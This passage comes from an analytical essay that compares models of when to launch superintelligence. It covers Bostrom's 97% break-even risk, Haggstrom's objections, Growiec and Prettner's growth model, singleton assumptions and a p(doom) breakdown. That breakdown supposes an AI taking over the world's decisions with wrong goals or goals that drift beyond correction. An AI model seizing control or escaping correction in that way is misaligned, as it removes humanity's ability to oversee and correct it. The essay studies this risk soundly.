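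Individual break-even risks also differ from the average. At a 3% discount rate, the risk is about 76% for someone with ten years left to live and about 31% for someone with seventy. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would also usually favour an earlier launch.

The 2.5% annual death rate in Bostrom's model is about three times the rate implied by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is roughly 0.8% a year for a world of about 8 billion. The model gives people the same death rate at every age, whereas most real deaths come late in life. This doesn't affect the 97%, which depends only on the average number of years left, but it does matter with discounting. If people's remaining years were spread evenly between 0 and 80, the average would still be 40, but the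 break-even risk at a 3% discount rate would be 36% instead of 44%.

The assumed death rate matters even more if people can wait, because the model's rate is about three times too high for the first years of a delay. If safety improves by 10% a year, using today's actual death rate would lower the risk at which launching is best for people alive today from 19% to about 6%.

### The dispute over the 97%

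The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper ignores everyone who has not yet been born. He finds this especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism. Bostrom says that he is leaving future generations for later work and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Haggstrom thinks this allows a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a more defensible one when challenged. Several people who discussed the paper online made the same complaint. Their complaint is fair as to the wording, because the paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate comparison for developing superintelligence without adding that this is true only if future people don't count.

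Counting future people can raise or lower the break-even risk, depending on whether the ongoing danger lasts. With the base case's hazards, the break-even risk rises slightly, from 97% to 99%, because humanity also faces a danger that would eventually destroy it. The objection is strong if that danger would pass anyway. If the hazard fell to 0.01% per century after three centuries without superintelligence, the break-even risk for humanity would be 2.9%. People alive today can't wait three centuries, so their break-even risk would still be 97%.

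Counting future people also makes a large difference when the launch can wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current value. By Bostrom's formula, people alive today do best if the launch happens after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. If they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years and halve the risk to 16%.

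Haggstrom's second objection is that the model counts how long and how well people live but not what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after they are gone. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would think the question was mad. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, though only those already alive, and suggests that it roughly cancels out because the young and the old care about each other.

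Bostrom also defends the value of very long lives against what he calls the "full cup" view, that living much past seventy adds little. A 30-year-old who held that view would get almost nothing from the extra 1,360 years unless those years were also much better. He thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it provides little evidence about the value of an eighth century of life.

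Haggstrom's third objection is that Bostrom leaves out consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Changing the inputs can't answer this objection, because a consent requirement limits who may take the gamble however good the odds are.

One online critic objected to how Bostrom's model measures risk. Bostrom notes in passing that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance of killing everyone therefore scores the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The critic argued that nearly everyone would find the second plan monstrous, even though it is better for future generations because some people survive to have children.

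Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, and that it was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress. He is right about what the formula proves, but he also concedes that life expectancy leaves out much of what people would need to know before deciding. Anyone who quotes the 97% should include that qualification.

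Other critics pointed out that medicine could also improve without superintelligence. If ordinary research raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 100, the break-even risk would fall only to 93% without discounting. At a 3% discount rate, it would fall from 44% to 23%.

### Jones and the curvature of utility

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) is about growth. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up the economy but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner therefore chooses the total risk, which is the figure to compare with an establishment risk. For example, a yearly risk of 0.5% adds up to about 10% over 21 years.

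Bostrom reports Jones's findings that the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and that the planner tolerates much more total risk if AI also lowers death rates.

Growiec and Prettner use a standard utility function that shows why. If C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, its value is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where the curvature θ, like γ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount and there is no upper limit. When θ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1). Someone already close to that ceiling has little to gain from even unlimited wealth, and everything to lose from extinction.

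A second century of life at the same standard of living adds as much as the first, apart from discounting, so this ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. This is why adding lower death rates to a growth model can change its results so much.

### Growiec and Prettner's planner

In Growiec and Prettner's main case, a successful AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The discount rate is 3% and θ is 1.5, which they consider realistic. A failure kills everyone immediately and is worth nothing. No other extinction risk exists on either path, and the planner can't wait.

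The break-even risk is 0.28%. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives it as 0.0028% in one passage, but its table and later discussion agree on the higher figure. The lower figure comes from adding a percentage sign to the fraction 0.0028.

Most changes to the inputs make little difference to the break-even risk. It is 0.11% if AI raises growth only to 5%, and 0.08% if the discount rate is 0.2%. The curvature θ has a far greater effect. The break-even risk is 45% when θ is 1 and about 0.001% when θ is 2. When θ is 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

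The starting level of consumption is an important input to these results. The published figures for θ = 1, 1.5 and 2 can all be reproduced by assuming that people today consume 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. If 47,000 is a yearly amount in dollars, the minimum is one dollar a year, which nobody could live on. This starting level also puts people within half a percent of the ceiling on utility when θ is 1.5, so no amount of growth could justify even a half-percent risk.

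The next table shows the results with a minimum of a dollar a day. The last column keeps the original minimum but counts only people alive today, and applies Bostrom's death rates to them before and after a successful launch.

| Curvature (θ) | Break-even risk as published | Minimum of a dollar a day | Original minimum, with Bostrom's death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 63% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 5.4% | 44% |
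| 2 | 0.001% | 0.4% | 44% |

With θ at 1.5, a 10% risk becomes acceptable once the minimum passes about $1,200 a year. The minimum matters so much because, in the model, being alive at that level is no better than being dead. Setting it is therefore an assumption about the value of failure, though it looks like a choice of units.

The last column explains most of the disagreement with Bostrom. At a 3% discount rate, his model also gives 44%. Growiec and Prettner's planner refuses nearly all risk because success makes people richer but doesn't extend their lives, whereas people in Bostrom's model accept a great deal of risk because success makes them live 35 times as long. If superintelligence would do both, the published 0.28% is far too low for people alive today, but not necessarily for humanity, which can outlive its members.

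Growiec and Prettner also write that a more patient planner accepts a higher immediate risk. This holds in their table when θ is 1, but in their main case greater patience lowers the break-even risk, from 0.28% at a discount rate of 3% to 0.08% at a rate of 0.2%. When utility has a ceiling, people end up close to it with or without AI, so the benefit of faster growth comes in the early years, which a patient planner gives less of the total weight.

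The second result does not independently support the first. It assumes that extinction is certain but delayed, and finds that the planner would build the AI only if extinction came at least 196 years later. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 has about 0.28% of the total weight, so the planner is accepting the same loss in both cases.

Some of their figures for the value of safety also need interpreting. When θ is 1, they find that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. But that consumption is in a world where the AI has succeeded and the economy grows by 30% a year, so giving up 87.5% of it would leave people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. That still seems a reasonable sacrifice to avoid a 10% chance of extinction, but it is much less painful than giving up seven-eighths of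 today's income for good.

The largest omission, for anyone weighing a singleton, is the danger it would remove. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI might reduce other extinction risks, but they think it might also increase them, and that AI itself is far more dangerous than the rest. They suggest that natural risks alone would leave humanity an expected future of at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of 10 to 100. A starting point of 300,000 years then implies a hazard of 0.33% to 3.3% per century, which includes the base case's 1%.

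If we add the base case's two hazards to their model, the break-even risk rises from 0.28% to only 0.61% at a 3% discount rate, because most of the protection comes too late to have much present value. At a 0.2% discount rate, it rises from 0.08% to 4.8%. The omission therefore hardly affects their main case, but it would seriously mislead someone who used their low-discount results to judge whether to found a singleton.

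### Which models assume a singleton?

A model in which success ends all other dangers in effect assumes a singleton, or something equally protective, even if the word "singleton" never appears. Binder's timing model makes this assumption by treating a permanently safe world as the only goal. McAleese comes close to it by expecting an aligned superintelligence to protect humanity through later transitions.

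Restoring the hazard from wars and other rivalries after a success shows how much a result depends on this assumption. The result of Bostrom's go/no-go model barely changes. He expects superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new weapons, but if an extinction hazard of 1% per century remained, life expectancy after a success would fall only from 1,400 years to about 1,230, and the break-even risk from 97.1% to 96.7%. Almost all the benefit comes from ending ageing, which doesn't require a single power, so his 97% is not evidence for founding a singleton in particular. In the base case, by contrast, the gamble would serve no purpose if the same 1% remained.

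Growiec and Prettner assume something very like a singleton. In their successful scenario, AI permanently takes over the world's main decisions, and they expect that one system might dominate even if several appeared at once. But their main calculation does not count ending wars as a benefit of this arrangement, because it assumes no extinction risk in the world without it.

The paper compares singleton and multipolar outcomes directly only in a footnote, which says that a lasting balance of power between rival AI systems would also be bad for people's influence and access to resources. It gives no probability or value for either outcome, so readers can't use the footnote to calculate the difference between p and q that a proper comparison needs.

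Their way of breaking down the risk is more useful. They multiply the chance that someone builds transformative AI (p₁) by the chance that it takes over (p₂), and then by the chance that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃) or go wrong later without anyone being able to correct them (p₄):

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The risk from a takeover is p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄, which can be much higher than p(doom). If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%, but the risk once AI takes over is 75%. In another of the paper's examples, AI is certain to arrive and 80% likely to take over, and p₃ and p₄ are both 10%. p(doom) is then 15%, and the risk after a takeover is 19%. Two people who quote nearly the same p(doom) could therefore disagree by a factor of four about the risk of founding a singleton.

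Any part of this risk that would arise only after several centuries belongs in the singleton's own hazard, not in p.

### Common errors and their symptoms

Many mistakes leave a recognisable mark on the result, so it's often possible to suspect one before finding it.

| Error | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Using people's death rate as the extinction hazard | The gamble breaks even within a few years |
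| Mixing up years and centuries, or fractions and percentages | The result is wrong by a factor of about 100 |
| Setting the residual hazard to zero | Without discounting, the break-even risk is 100% whatever the baseline hazard is |
| Leaving out the danger that success would remove | Success is worth nothing unless it makes life richer, better or longer |
| Counting extinction in the discount rate as well as the hazard | Moving the same risk from one input to the other changes the verdict |
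| Counting the whole founding risk again in every century of the baseline | The gamble breaks even within about a century, however dangerous the founding is |
| Using overall p(doom) as the establishment risk | Founding a singleton looks safer merely because people seem less likely to try |
| Treating the break-even risk as the best risk to run | Faster safety research makes no difference to the advice |

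Counting the wrong people is a harder error to spot, because Bostrom's 97% for individuals and the base case's 99% for humanity appear to support each other. They diverge under a 3% discount rate, which lowers the first to 44% and the second to 0.33%.
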